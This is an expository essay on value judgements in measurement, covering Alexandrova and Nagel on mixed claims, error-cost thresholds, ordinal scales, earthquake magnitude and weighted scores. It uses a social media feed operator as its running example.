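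- It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
- The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about what that variable is. ("Prudential" means concerned with what is good for a person.)

"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with surveys and measurements of stress hormones, but they first have to decide what well-being is. Psychologists mostly choose between three answers: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning.

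Each definition of well-being excludes some findings before the research begins. Psychologists who measure life satisfaction cannot find that someone who complains all the time is doing well, and those who measure only feelings cannot find this of a tormented artist. The choice also affects results that matter to governments. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, cites Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's finding that different aspects of people's experience are related differently to income. How much money matters to well-being therefore depends on which aspect a researcher takes well-being to be.

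Her main objection to the conditional form is that somebody still has to choose O. She considers three ways a follower of Nagel might choose O without relying on a scientist's values, and rejects each one.

Researchers could define well-being as whatever the people they study mean by it. But people within one community disagree about well-being, and any rule for resolving their disagreement is a value judgement. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that researchers could keep their own values out by using the majority's notion or by reporting how many people hold each notion.

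Peters is right about the researchers' own ideas of well-being, but using the majority's notion means judging that the majority should prevail. Reporting the whole distribution of users' views avoids that judgement but gives no verdict. Suppose 55 per cent of users take well-being to be satisfaction with life, 45 per cent take it to be enjoyment, and a new ranking raises satisfaction but lowers enjoyment. The operator can publish all of this and still not know whether the ranking is an improvement.

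Researchers could make a conditional claim for each theory of well-being. Alexandrova asks why they should stop at the three theories psychologists favour, since other traditions have identified well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Nobody can study them all, and she thinks choosing among them requires a judgement about which are plausible. Peters answers that a researcher may pick a definition just because nobody has studied it yet. He adds that Nagel never objected to scientists choosing topics they care about.

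This defends a research literature well, since a literature can add definitions one at a time. It is less useful to an operator, who may consult a dozen measures but can show only one post first.

Moral philosophers or elected representatives could choose the standard, and scientists could then apply it. Alexandrova objects that researchers still have to make value judgements after the research has started. Those who define well-being as authentic happiness need to decide what counts as authentic. Economists who define it as getting what one prefers have to separate "clean" preferences from ones that carry no authority, and studies of children refer to "healthy" parental involvement.

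An ethicist could join the laboratory and answer such questions as they arose, but Alexandrova's deeper complaint is that the arrangement wastes scientists' factual knowledge, which can improve their judgement about values. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

Peters replies that an ethicist who ignored this knowledge would be doing the job badly, so the division of labour need not waste it. Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, adds that a scientist can defend her definition at length elsewhere in an article, as long as her conclusion is conditional. These replies answer the charge of waste, but the recurring judgements remain. If an ethics board gives the operator a definition of "informative", his raters will still have to decide whether it covers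 cases the board did not foresee, such as a satirical sketch about the flood defences or a true report that leaves out the one fact residents need. Their decisions will shape the result.

Peters also doubts that mixed claims make science value-laden. One could say that defining a concept comes before science, so everything after the definition is free of values. He does not insist on drawing the line there, but he points out that drawing it elsewhere also takes a value judgement, about what should count as science. Where the line falls hardly matters for a company, because it has to both define "informative" and measure it, and the definition affects what users see no matter which department writes it.

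The most useful contribution to this dispute is Holroyd's distinction between two questions that he thinks Alexandrova conflates: whether scientists should state their conclusions conditionally, and whether doing so makes their work value-free. He answers yes to the first and no to the second, because scientists still need values to choose which conditional to investigate. Alexandrova's argument about the choice of O supports his second answer and does not count against his first.

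### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova warns of two dangers in using mixed claims. One is imposition, which means building a view of well-being into research when the people whose well-being is at stake have good reason to reject it. For example, eminent economists have proposed measuring a nation's well-being by the average ratio of its people's positive to negative emotions. Citizens could fairly object that they also care about kindness, mutual trust or a sustainable way of life.

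Inattention is failing to notice that one has made a value judgement. Some economists treat preference satisfaction, as shown by what people are willing to pay, as the definition of well-being, and so see no need to defend it. Alexandrova reports a British Treasury economist telling a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

The conditional form directly counters inattention, because anyone who writes "if well-being is what people will pay for" has to notice that it might be something else. Holroyd describes how the form also helps other researchers. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it is strongly correlated with how much they save over their lives. If she reports only that class and saving are correlated, another economist who defines class by occupation may wrongly assume that her result holds for his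 definition. With an "if" clause, he would see the difference, and somebody might then test whether occupation gives the same result.

Nagel agreed that social scientists should state their value assumptions in full, but said that this came close to asking for perfection, because people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He expected criticism from researchers with other values to expose more of these assumptions than social scientists' own resolve to disclose them would.

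Peters thinks conditional claims also help against imposition. They do as long as nobody acts on them, since a citizen who rejects the definition can reject whatever depends on it. But people read research to act on it. In Alexandrova's example, a scientist who announces that happy workers are more productive should expect employers to use the finding to identify miserable workers and fire them.

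A conditional claim also can't guide a decision until somebody accepts its condition. Given "If informative means O, then ranking A is more informative than ranking B", the operator can conclude that A is more informative only if he accepts that O is what "informative" means. To conclude that he should use A, he must also accept that the feed's purpose is to inform people. The researcher has kept the value judgement out of her report by leaving it to him, and once he acts on it, users receive ranking A whether or not they agree. Alexandrova's own remedy is a set of rules for making such judgements openly and consulting the people they affect.

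### Value freedom as a direction to aim in

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, hold that scientists should "act as if science should be value-free". They accept for the sake of argument that value-free science is unachievable, and that it might be undesirable even if it could be achieved, but they do not think it follows that scientists should stop trying to keep values out.

They illustrate this with a treasure hunt. A friend has buried treasure in a featureless desert, at the reachable point closest to a giant red rock. A crevasse surrounds the rock and snakes cover it, so nobody can reach it or would want to. The best way to find the treasure is still to walk towards the rock until you can get no closer. Scientists likewise cannot tell in advance how few value judgements they could manage with, partly because new methods keep changing the answer. Before Ronald Fisher introduced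 randomised experiments, for example, researchers could hardly conceive of some of the biases that randomisation removes.

Menon and Stegenga give three reasons for trying to keep values out of science. Values can lead scientists to false conclusions, as when Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics because he thought a rival theory fitted Soviet principles better. Scientists who advise governments may also slip their own values into policies that ought to reflect those of citizens. And the public may trust science more if it does not depend on scientists' politics.

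To measure progress, they count what they call bifurcation points. A bifurcation point is a place in the reasoning from evidence to conclusion where two sets of values that people actually hold would lead to incompatible conclusions. Suppose one analyst counts a post as informative if the user learns something new from it, and another only if it helps the user do something. From the same data, the first concludes that the new ranking made the feed more informative, and the second denies it. The analysts can remove the bifurcation point by reporting together that the ranking is better by one definition and worse by the other. Both can accept that statement, and the operator learns more from it than from either separate conclusion.

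Economists can do the same with poverty. Menon and Stegenga note that Britain had more poverty than France in the 1980s on some definitions and less on others. An economist who mentions only the definition that suits her hides that her conclusion depends on it.

Their ideal covers only the step from evidence to conclusion, and leaves scientists free to use values in choosing their questions, their methods and how to present their results. If the two analysts agree to treat "new to the user" and "useful to the user" as separate concepts, they no longer contradict each other and the bifurcation point disappears. But the operator, who asked for an informative feed, still has to decide which of the two he wanted.

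Other philosophers disagree about whether the ideal is worth reviving. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’*, argues for minimising the influence of values when scientists accept or reject claims, without trying to exclude it. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reviews many recent defences of value-free science and finds that they generally fail. The practical advice in Menon and Stegenga's paper is still useful to someone running a feed, because even a critic who wants more values in science can agree that analysts should say when their conclusion would change under a definition that other people hold.

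### Descriptive measures involve the same choices

*We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) shows why an operator cannot avoid value judgements simply by measuring something purely descriptive instead of a thick concept. Ohnesorge calls a choice value-laden if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not value-laden, because nothing of moral importance depends on it. Choosing between thermometers and people's impressions to measure global temperature is not value-laden either, because the evidence clearly favours thermometers.

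Carbon emissions do qualify, even though a tonne of carbon dioxide is a descriptive quantity. When a factory in one country makes goods for people in another, a statistician can assign the emissions to either the producing country or the consuming one. In an invented example, factories and homes in Northland emit 100 million tonnes a year, including 30 million from making goods for Southland. Southland emits 60 million tonnes and exports nothing.

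| | Counted by production | Counted by consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Northland | 100 million tonnes | 70 million tonnes |
| Southland | 60 million tonnes | 90 million tonnes |
| Total | 160 million tonnes | 160 million tonnes |

Both columns are accurate and have the same total. But if a treaty requires the larger emitter to make the deeper cuts, the counting method determines which country that is. Measuring the air cannot show which method is right, because the choice depends on who should be held responsible for the emissions.

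Social media feeds raise the same question. Suppose one user writes a false post about flood defences and another shares it with ten thousand people. An operator who wants to demote the sources of false posts can count it against the writer or against the person who shared it. Either count can be checked against the platform's records, but the choice determines which person is ranked lower.

Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, suggests that in many mixed claims, values guide the choice of a definition, but the resulting concept may be purely descriptive. That would explain how two people with opposed values can use the same definition and get the same number. It also means that a reader cannot tell from the number, or even from the definition, that anyone made a value judgement unless she knows what the alternatives were.

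### How sure is sure enough?

A value judgement remains even after everyone has agreed on what to measure, because the evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner made this point in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. In his example, a manufacturer should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

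Suppose a feed's classifier estimates the probability p that a post giving medical advice is harmful, and the operator must either hide the post or show it. Let a be the loss from wrongly hiding a harmless post and b the loss from wrongly showing a harmful one, and assume that correct decisions incur no loss.

- If he hides the post, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a.
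- If he shows it, he is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pb.

Hiding is the better choice when (1 − p)a is less than pb, which rearranges to

p > a/(a + b).

An operator who thinks showing a harmful post is four times as bad as hiding a harmless one sets a at 1 and b at 4. His threshold is 1/5, so he hides any post with a higher probability of harm. His colleague worries more about silencing people who are right, so she sets a at 4 and b at 1, which gives her a threshold of 4/5.

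Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 posts a 0.5 probability of being harmful, and its estimates are accurate, so about 50 of the posts are harmful. The operator counts a loss of 50 for hiding them all and 200 for showing them all, so he hides them. His colleague counts the reverse, so she shows them. They agree on the definition of harm and on every probability, but users would see 100 more posts under her policy than under his.

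The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so anyone who knows the threshold can work out the judgement behind it. A platform that hides posts above 0.9 is acting as if wrongly hiding a post were nine times as bad as wrongly showing one. A threshold of 0.5 also reflects a value judgement, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept for advice about drug doses. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because it is the software's default has made that judgement without thinking about it.

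The consequences of misjudging a post have no bearing on whether it is harmful. Lewens gives the example of a scientist who must predict whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea within five years. If she wrongly predicts a collapse, people may leave their homes for nothing, and if she wrongly rules one out, they may be hurt. Both risks help to determine how much evidence she should require, but the misery of moving house does not make the coast any more stable. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose position Lewens examines, concludes that values may help to set the standard of evidence but may never serve as evidence. By that rule, an operator's dislike of a politician is no reason to raise the estimated probability that her posts are harmful.

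Nagel also discussed the argument about errors, using the example of a batch of medicine that makes three out of a hundred guinea pigs gravely ill. He agreed that an experimenter who must sell or destroy the batch has to weigh lives against money, but he denied that all research is like this. A physicist choosing between two hypotheses about energy exchanges in atoms may care only about getting it right. This is a fair reply for theoretical physics, but it doesn't apply to a platform, which acts on every estimate it makes.

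Rudner also answered the proposal, later taken up by Jeffrey, that scientists should report only probabilities. An engineer who reports a probability of 0.5 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, and she had to decide that her evidence for it was good enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument. But she defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that they have to communicate their results in a usable form.

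The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a way round this, which Menon and Stegenga discuss. If people dispute an exact probability, the scientist can report a range, or something even vaguer, that everyone agrees the evidence supports. A report that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is enough for both the operator and his colleague, since the whole range is above his threshold and below hers, but it would not help a manager whose threshold was 0.5. Vaguer reports are easier to agree on but harder to act on, and how much vagueness to accept is a further practical decision.

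Better evidence can also make the difference in values irrelevant. If a doctor reads one of the disputed posts, its probability of being harmful may move from 0.5 to 0.95 or 0.05. At 0.95 both the operator and his colleague would hide the post, and at 0.05 both would show it, even though they still disagree about which mistake is worse. But doctors cannot read everything, so for most posts with middling probabilities, the decision will depend on the weights somebody has assigned to the two mistakes.

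## When does a number measure a quality rather than only label it?

The operator who sets a at 1 and b at 4 could write 10 and 40 instead, and his threshold for hiding a post would still be 1/5. If he wrote 1 and 2, he would still rank showing a harmful post as the worse mistake, but his threshold would rise to 1/3. So his calculation requires one mistake to be four times as bad as the other, not just worse, and he has to be able to explain what that means.

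Whether numbers measure a quality depends on whether the relations between them match relations between the things they stand for. An account number only distinguishes one user from another, and nobody would average two of them. A satisfaction score of 4 looks more like a temperature than an account number, but the same digit can appear in all three, so the digit alone doesn't show whether the score measures satisfaction.

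### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) thought they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and distinguished four kinds of scale. Each scale has to meet its own condition and those of the scales above it in the table.

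| Scale | What must hold among the things measured | Changes that leave the scale intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any two are either the same or different in some respect | Any new labels, as long as different classes keep different ones | 1 for a video, 2 for an article |
| Ordinal | They have a consistent order: if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
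| Interval | The differences between them are comparable in size | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant, or both | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | There is a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. This remains true in Fahrenheit, where each rise is 18 degrees. But a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The numbers on a thermometer also don't establish that the two rises are equal, so that claim needs a separate justification. Stevens's was that people mark off equal intervals of temperature by equal volumes of expansion.

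The kind of scale depends on what the number is supposed to measure. Viewing time has a ratio scale, since four minutes is exactly twice as long as two. But if an operator uses minutes as a proxy for benefit, a user who watched for four minutes did not necessarily benefit twice as much as one who watched for two, or even benefit more. An account number can do more than label if the company assigns numbers in order of joining, because a lower number then means an older account. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise the use of Stevens's four types to guide the design of statistical software. The account number suggests one reason for caution, which is that software cannot determine what a number is for from its digits alone.

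Stevens was willing to call even the numbering of football players measurement, though he saw no point in arguing with anyone who found this absurd. In *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement*, Mari, Maul and colleagues object to so broad a definition because people trust measurements more than guesses, yet a guess at a stranger's height is also a number. They also deny that measurement has to produce a number on a quantitative scale. This matters for a goal such as informativeness, which may have no such scale.

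### Why an average can change sides

Suppose three users rate feed A and three others rate feed B, from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). Feed A gets 1, 4 and 4, and feed B gets 2, 3 and 3. The operator averages the ratings and prefers A. An analyst then relabels the four grades as 0, 8, 9 and 10, which keeps their order.

| | Ratings | Mean | Median | Relabelled ratings | Mean | Median |
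|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 4 | 0, 10, 10 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Feed B | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 8, 9, 9 | 8.67 | 9 |

B now has the higher mean, although no user has changed her mind. If the ratings are only ordinal, both sets of labels are equally good, so we cannot tell from the ratings which feed has the higher average satisfaction.

A little algebra shows what the operator had assumed. Call the step from grade 1 to grade 2 g₁ and the step from grade 3 to grade 4 g₃. Feed A has one user a step below B's lowest rater and two users a step above B's other two, so

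mean of A − mean of B = (2g₃ − g₁)/3.

A wins if the top step is more than half as large as the bottom one. With the labels 1 to 4, both steps are 1, so A wins. With the new labels, the bottom step, g₁, is 8 and the top step, g₃, is 1, so B wins. If moving a user from "very dissatisfied" to "dissatisfied" matters far more than moving her from "satisfied" to "very satisfied", the second set of labels is more accurate. The operator's average depended on how much each of these improvements matters, although he made no judgment about that when he typed 1, 2, 3, 4.

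The median, the middle rating, favours A under both sets of labels. Stevens observed that this holds for any relabelling that keeps the order, because the same user stays in the middle. But using the median still involves a value judgement, because it would be the same if A's unhappy user were merely dissatisfied. An operator who relies on it has decided that how badly the feed serves her doesn't matter.

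For some comparisons, relabeling the grades cannot change which mean is higher. A would have the higher mean under any labels that keep the grades in order if at least as many of A's users as of B's reached each grade, and more did for at least one grade. Neither A nor B meets this condition here, because all three of B's users reached grade 2 but only two of A's did, and two of A's users reached grade 4 but none of B's did. It is therefore sensible to look at all the ratings before averaging them. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend that researchers comparing answers under two conditions first test for an order between the whole distributions.

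Economists have argued for years about how much this undermines research on happiness. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) worked out the conditions under which survey answers can show which of two groups is happier on average. They concluded that these conditions are unlikely ever to hold unless researchers make further assumptions about how happiness is distributed. In nine prominent areas of research, the data did not meet the conditions.

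Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked how uneven the steps would have to be before published results changed. They measured unevenness from 0, where all the steps are equal, to 1, where a single step takes up the whole range. They re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contain some 28,000 estimates. If any order-preserving labels are allowed, about 60 per cent of the results can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise well-being appears to lower it. If the labels can be only as uneven as those people plausibly use, the share is about 25 per cent.

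To find out how much unevenness is plausible, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to space the eleven numbers along a line to show how they had understood the scale. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, average unevenness was about 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, and three other methods gave similar results. The sliders started in random positions, which would have scored about 0.3 if nobody had moved them. Compared with that, 0.17 is still some way from even spacing, though imprecise answers would also raise the figure.

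On the same measure, the labels 0, 8, 9 and 10 score 0.7, so their spacing is far more uneven than the average respondent's. But the two feeds already tie with the labels 0, 6, 11 and 14, which score only 0.19. Although the comparison is rough because the survey used a longer scale and a different question, it suggests that the operator should not be confident that A is ahead.

Stevens himself wrote that means of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that banning them would probably serve no good purpose, because they often lead to fruitful results. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, also rejects a general ban and asks when ordinal scores can support a claim about group averages. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results support using such averages for some purposes. Nearly all estimates that were very unlikely to be due to chance stayed significant whatever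 the labels. Comparisons of size depended more on the labels. The estimated effects of losing a job and of a fall in income both usually kept their sign, but the amount of income that would make up for a lost job varied a great deal even under plausible labels.

A company can therefore use averaged satisfaction scores with some confidence when the difference between them is large and clear, and has the same direction under any reasonable spacing of the grades. It has much less reason to report that one change to the feed did twice as much good as another. It can also easily publish how many users chose each grade, so that readers can try their own spacing.

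### How earthquakes acquired a size

Earthquake size once posed much the same measurement problem as satisfaction. Ohnesorge presents its history as a rare success in turning a value-laden concept into a quantity, but also as a warning about what can be lost in the process.

The first widely used earthquake scales measured intensity, meaning how strongly an earthquake shook a particular place and its effects there. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria ranging from faint seismograph readings to "general panic" and "great disaster". One earthquake had many intensities, high in a town near the fault and low in a distant one. Nothing justified treating the step from level III to level V as equal to the step from V to VII. Even the order of the levels was unreliable, because the seismograph, the behaviour of the residents and the state of the buildings could each indicate a different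 level for the same earthquake in the same place.

Intensity was still very useful. Residents of earthquake-prone regions helped design the scales and sent in reports of what they had felt and seen. The criteria were things they cared about and could check. Seismologists mapped the reports, as they did after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. The maps helped them locate faults and identify areas at risk, and could guide decisions about where people should live and how to build.

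In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, its magnitude. He took the largest swing A that a seismograph recorded at a distance d from the epicentre, and compared it with the swing A₀ that a standard small shock would produce at the same distance:

M = log₁₀(A/A₀).

Suppose the standard shock would leave a trace of 0.001 millimetres at 100 kilometres. An earthquake that leaves a trace of 1 millimetre at that distance has magnitude 3, and one that leaves a trace of 10 millimetres has magnitude 4. Each additional unit means a trace ten times as large, so a difference of one means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

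In Larroulet Philippi's reconstruction, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Richter treated an earthquake's size as whatever caused differences in the needle's swing once other influences, such as distance, were removed, rather than simply declaring that the swing was the size. He used only data from Southern California to keep the rock and the type of earthquake roughly constant. This made the idea testable. Stations at different distances should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and if one earthquake swings the needle ten times as far as another at one distance, it should do so at every distance. Richter would have had to revise or drop a scale that failed these tests.

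With Beno Gutenberg, Richter later extended the scale to the rest of the world by modelling the effects of the Earth's interior, the depth of the earthquake, the type of wave and the instrument. Seismologists hoped that magnitude roughly tracked the energy released. Keiiti Aki's seismic moment came closer to this. It describes what happens at the fault itself:

moment = rigidity of the rock × area of the fault that slips × distance it slips.

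If a 20-by-10-kilometre patch of fault slips one metre in rock with a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, the seismic moment is 6 × 10¹⁸ newton-metres. A slip of two metres would double it. Seismologists estimate the moment from recorded seismic waves and get consistent values across regions and instruments. They have also used it to discover details of the Earth's interior.

By then "size" referred to a mechanism underground, described by moment, rather than the shaking and destruction at the surface that intensity had described. An earthquake has only one moment, even though two towns at the same distance from the fault may suffer very differently if one is on rock and the other on soft sediment. Moment was therefore of little use for mapping local danger. Ohnesorge reports that in this century seismologists had to revive intensity scales, based on what people say they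 felt, to make progress on reducing risk and to work out how an earthquake's moment is related to the shaking in a given place.

Ohnesorge thinks the change of meaning was probably necessary, since about a century of work on intensity had produced no quantity. He argues that this creates a dilemma for philosophers who want the values of the people affected to guide the design of measures. The history supports him about intensity, which combined panic, damage to plaster and the swing of needles. It is less clear that getting a quantity required giving up local usefulness. Engineers record the peak acceleration of the ground at a given site, which is a local physical quantity. It leaves out panic and collapsed buildings, but someone deciding how strong to make a school could still use it.

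An operator who wants a precise measure of informativeness could make a similar trade. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures information in bits, according to how unpredictable a message is. Bits form a ratio scale with a true zero. But a page of random letters has more bits than a flood warning of the same length, so a feed that maximised bits would be unreadable. The operator could call this quantity information, but it would not be what he wanted from an informative feed.

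### Is well-being a quantity at all?

Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that satisfaction itself comes in amounts when they ask how unevenly people use a scale. The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that many psychological attributes do not come in amounts. If he is right about satisfaction, the step from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" has no true size to discover.

This objection was raised in the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner tried to measure the intensity of sensations. Johannes von Kries replied that it was "simply unfathomable" what it could mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. Jules Tannery pointed out that if an object in your hand gets steadily hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually becomes pain, which is a different kind of feeling.

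Michell's version, as Larroulet Philippi sets it out, runs as follows:

1. In a quantity such as length, differences vary only in amount. The difference between 1 and 2 centimetres is of the same kind as the difference between 2 and 4.
2. In many human attributes, the differences between degrees vary in kind.
3. Differences of different kinds are not larger or smaller than one another.
4. So these attributes have an order but no distances.

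Michell's main example is a scale of independence in old age, based on tasks such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything her neighbour can, and can also climb stairs, is more independent than he is. But losing the ability to climb stairs differs in kind from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees no single quantity of independence that one loss reduces more than the other. He extends the argument to abilities, traits and attitudes. Hard mathematics questions, for instance, require different skills from easy ones, as well as greater skill.

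Satisfaction with a feed may be similar. For one user, going from grade 1 to grade 2 might mean that the feed no longer upsets her, while going from 3 to 4 means that she learns something from it. If Michell is right, there is no fact about whether the top step is more than half as large as the bottom one for her. There is then also no fact about whether feed A or feed B wins, so a better survey could not find one.

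Günter Trendler reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. He argued in 2009 that physicists established their quantities by building apparatus that let them manipulate one factor and shield it from the rest, and that psychologists cannot control minds well enough to do the same.

Optimists about measuring well-being point to temperature. People began with a rough sense of hotter and colder, then built thermoscopes, which showed only the order, and eventually thermometers. This took centuries, and no single test proved that temperature was a quantity. Scientists assumed that it was, worked out what should follow, and became confident as their predictions came true. On this view, the failure to quantify well-being so far does not show that nobody ever will. Michell replies that some matters of degree turned out to be quantities, but this does not mean that all will.

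Larroulet Philippi finds three problems with the way Michell describes such attributes. First, the lack of a common stuff called independence proves little, because some quantities, such as gravitational force, are not stuff either. Second, if independence is only a set of abilities, it often lacks even an order. If one man can bathe but not climb stairs, and his neighbour can climb stairs but not bathe, neither is more independent than the other, but they are not equally independent. More importantly, many psychologists regard an attribute as the underlying cause of what a test records, distinct from those results as a fever's temperature is distinct from the shivering. Such a cause may vary only in amount even when its effects differ in kind.

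The earthquake case helps the optimists. The Rossi-Forel scale combined effects as different as falling plaster and panic, yet Richter found a quantity behind some of them. The case also counts against Trendler, because seismologists cannot produce earthquakes in a laboratory or shield them from other influences. But they had a well-tested physics of waves, and psychologists have nothing comparable for well-being.

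Larroulet Philippi accordingly argues that it is up to the optimists to propose a specific quantity, derive predictions that could fail, and revise the proposal when they do fail. He cites the Lexile programme for reading ability as a partial example. It specifies the difficulty of a text by the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, which makes tests like Richter's possible. Suppose Ann's odds of answering a question on an easy text correctly are 8 to 1 and Ben's are 4 to 1. If Ann's odds fall to 1 to 1 on a harder text, Ben's should fall to 1 to 2, because the ratio of her odds to his should stay the same. Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the programme has succeeded, and he reports that such work is rare. Critics of the field complain that researchers mostly apply ready-made statistical models without any theory of what they are measuring.

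Michell has therefore not shown that well-being cannot be a quantity, but nobody has yet done the work that would justify treating it as one. Even if somebody did, the result might resemble seismic moment, because a quantity that explained people's answers to satisfaction surveys could still leave out much of what they value in their lives.

Quantification may also be the wrong aim for some concepts. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) borrow the term *Ballung* from the philosopher Otto Neurath for concepts such as health, poverty and quality of life, which pack many features together with no central core or sharp edge, like a sprawling urban area. They think interval and ratio scales are inappropriate for such concepts. A researcher can pick out one precise feature, as Richter did, and lose much of the meaning. She can also list the features in a table or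 merge them into an index, which requires weighting them.

### When an order or a threshold is enough

Many decisions do not need a quantity. To fill ten places from a thousand posts, the operator needs to know which ten are best, but not how much better they are than the rest or how the other 990 rank.

The operator may not even need a complete order. Bradburn and colleagues note that a population which does well on every indicator of health ranks above one which does badly on all of them, however the indicators are weighted. When the results are mixed, they think there is often no fact about which population is healthier. A flood warning for the user's own street is more novel, useful and important than a count of the bricks in a stranger's wall, so the operator can drop the brick count without measuring anything. But the warning may be more useful than a local election report and matter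 less to the wider public, in which case the order doesn't rank the two.

Sometimes a pass mark is enough. Mari and colleagues describe sorting rigid objects by whether they are longer than one metre and shorter than two, which gives only a yes or a no even though length is a quantity. An operator can do the same with satisfaction by counting the users who reach a certain grade. The count is an ordinary number, and relabelling the grades doesn't change it as long as the pass mark is relabelled to match.

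But somebody has to choose the pass mark. In the example, feed B wins by three users to two if the pass mark is grade 2, the feeds tie with two users each at grade 3, and feed A wins by two to none at grade 4. A low pass mark favours the feed that fails nobody badly, while a high one favours the feed that delights the most people. Nobody can settle which aim is better from the ratings alone, but the choice is easy to state and argue about, unlike the spacing between grades hidden in an average.

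The order of the grades is not enough when one user's gain must be weighed against another's loss. Suppose a new ranking moves some users up from grade 3 to grade 4 and the same number down from 2 to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the two steps compare and on whether a grade means the same to different people. An operator who cannot answer those questions could avoid them by rejecting any ranking that leaves more than one user in twenty at the lowest grade, then choosing from the rest the one with the most users at the highest. Anyone with the survey results could check whether he had followed this rule. With only three ratings for each feed, the rule would reject A and keep B, and a critic who preferred A would have to argue that one in twenty is too strict.

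## Can several values be combined into one score?

An operator usually wants more than one thing from a feed. Suppose he wants it to be informative, enjoyable and civil, and has given two feeds a score out of ten for each quality. To choose between them, he takes a weighted average, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results, with weights that sum to 1.

| | Informativeness | Enjoyment | Civility | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 |
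|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.00 | 6.75 |
| Feed B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.00 |

Feed B wins with equal weights, and feed A wins if informativeness gets half the weight. The scores are the same in both cases, so anyone who says one feed is better overall has to defend a set of weights.

### What a weight commits the operator to

Feed A is four points ahead on informativeness, four behind on enjoyment and one behind on civility. If the three weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then

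score of A − score of B = 4w₁ − 4w₂ − w₃.

A weight is therefore a rate of exchange. An operator who gives informativeness a weight of 0.5 and enjoyment 0.25 will give up two points of enjoyment for one point of informativeness. The rate also depends on the scale. If raters marked civility out of 100 instead of 10, the same weight would make it count ten times as much. So "informativeness matters twice as much as enjoyment" has no clear meaning until someone says how much improvement in enjoyment is worth a given improvement in informativeness.

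The result of equal weighting depends on how somebody divided up the list of criteria, so it is less impartial than it looks. Suppose the operator splits informativeness into "tells users something new" and "tells users something useful", and each feed scores the same on both as it did on informativeness. With equal weights on the four resulting criteria, A averages 6.75 and B averages 6.00, just as if he had given informativeness half the total weight. Splitting a criterion can therefore change which feed wins.

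Equal weights can still be right, for example if three groups with an equal claim on the feed each asked for one of the goals. The operator should then give that equal claim as the reason. Not knowing which goal matters most is a weaker reason, because it would support equal weights for the list of four just as well.

An analyst might prefer to get the weights from data, by choosing those that best predict whether users come back next month. This is a reasonable statistical method, but it makes return visits the goal and values civility only insofar as it keeps people on the app. A public consultation could also supply weights, if people accept the way it was run. Or the operator could infer them by comparing particular feeds. If he thinks a feed scoring 7, 5 and 5 is exactly as good as one scoring 6, 7 and 5, he must make w₁ twice w₂, and he can test that ratio on other pairs of feeds.

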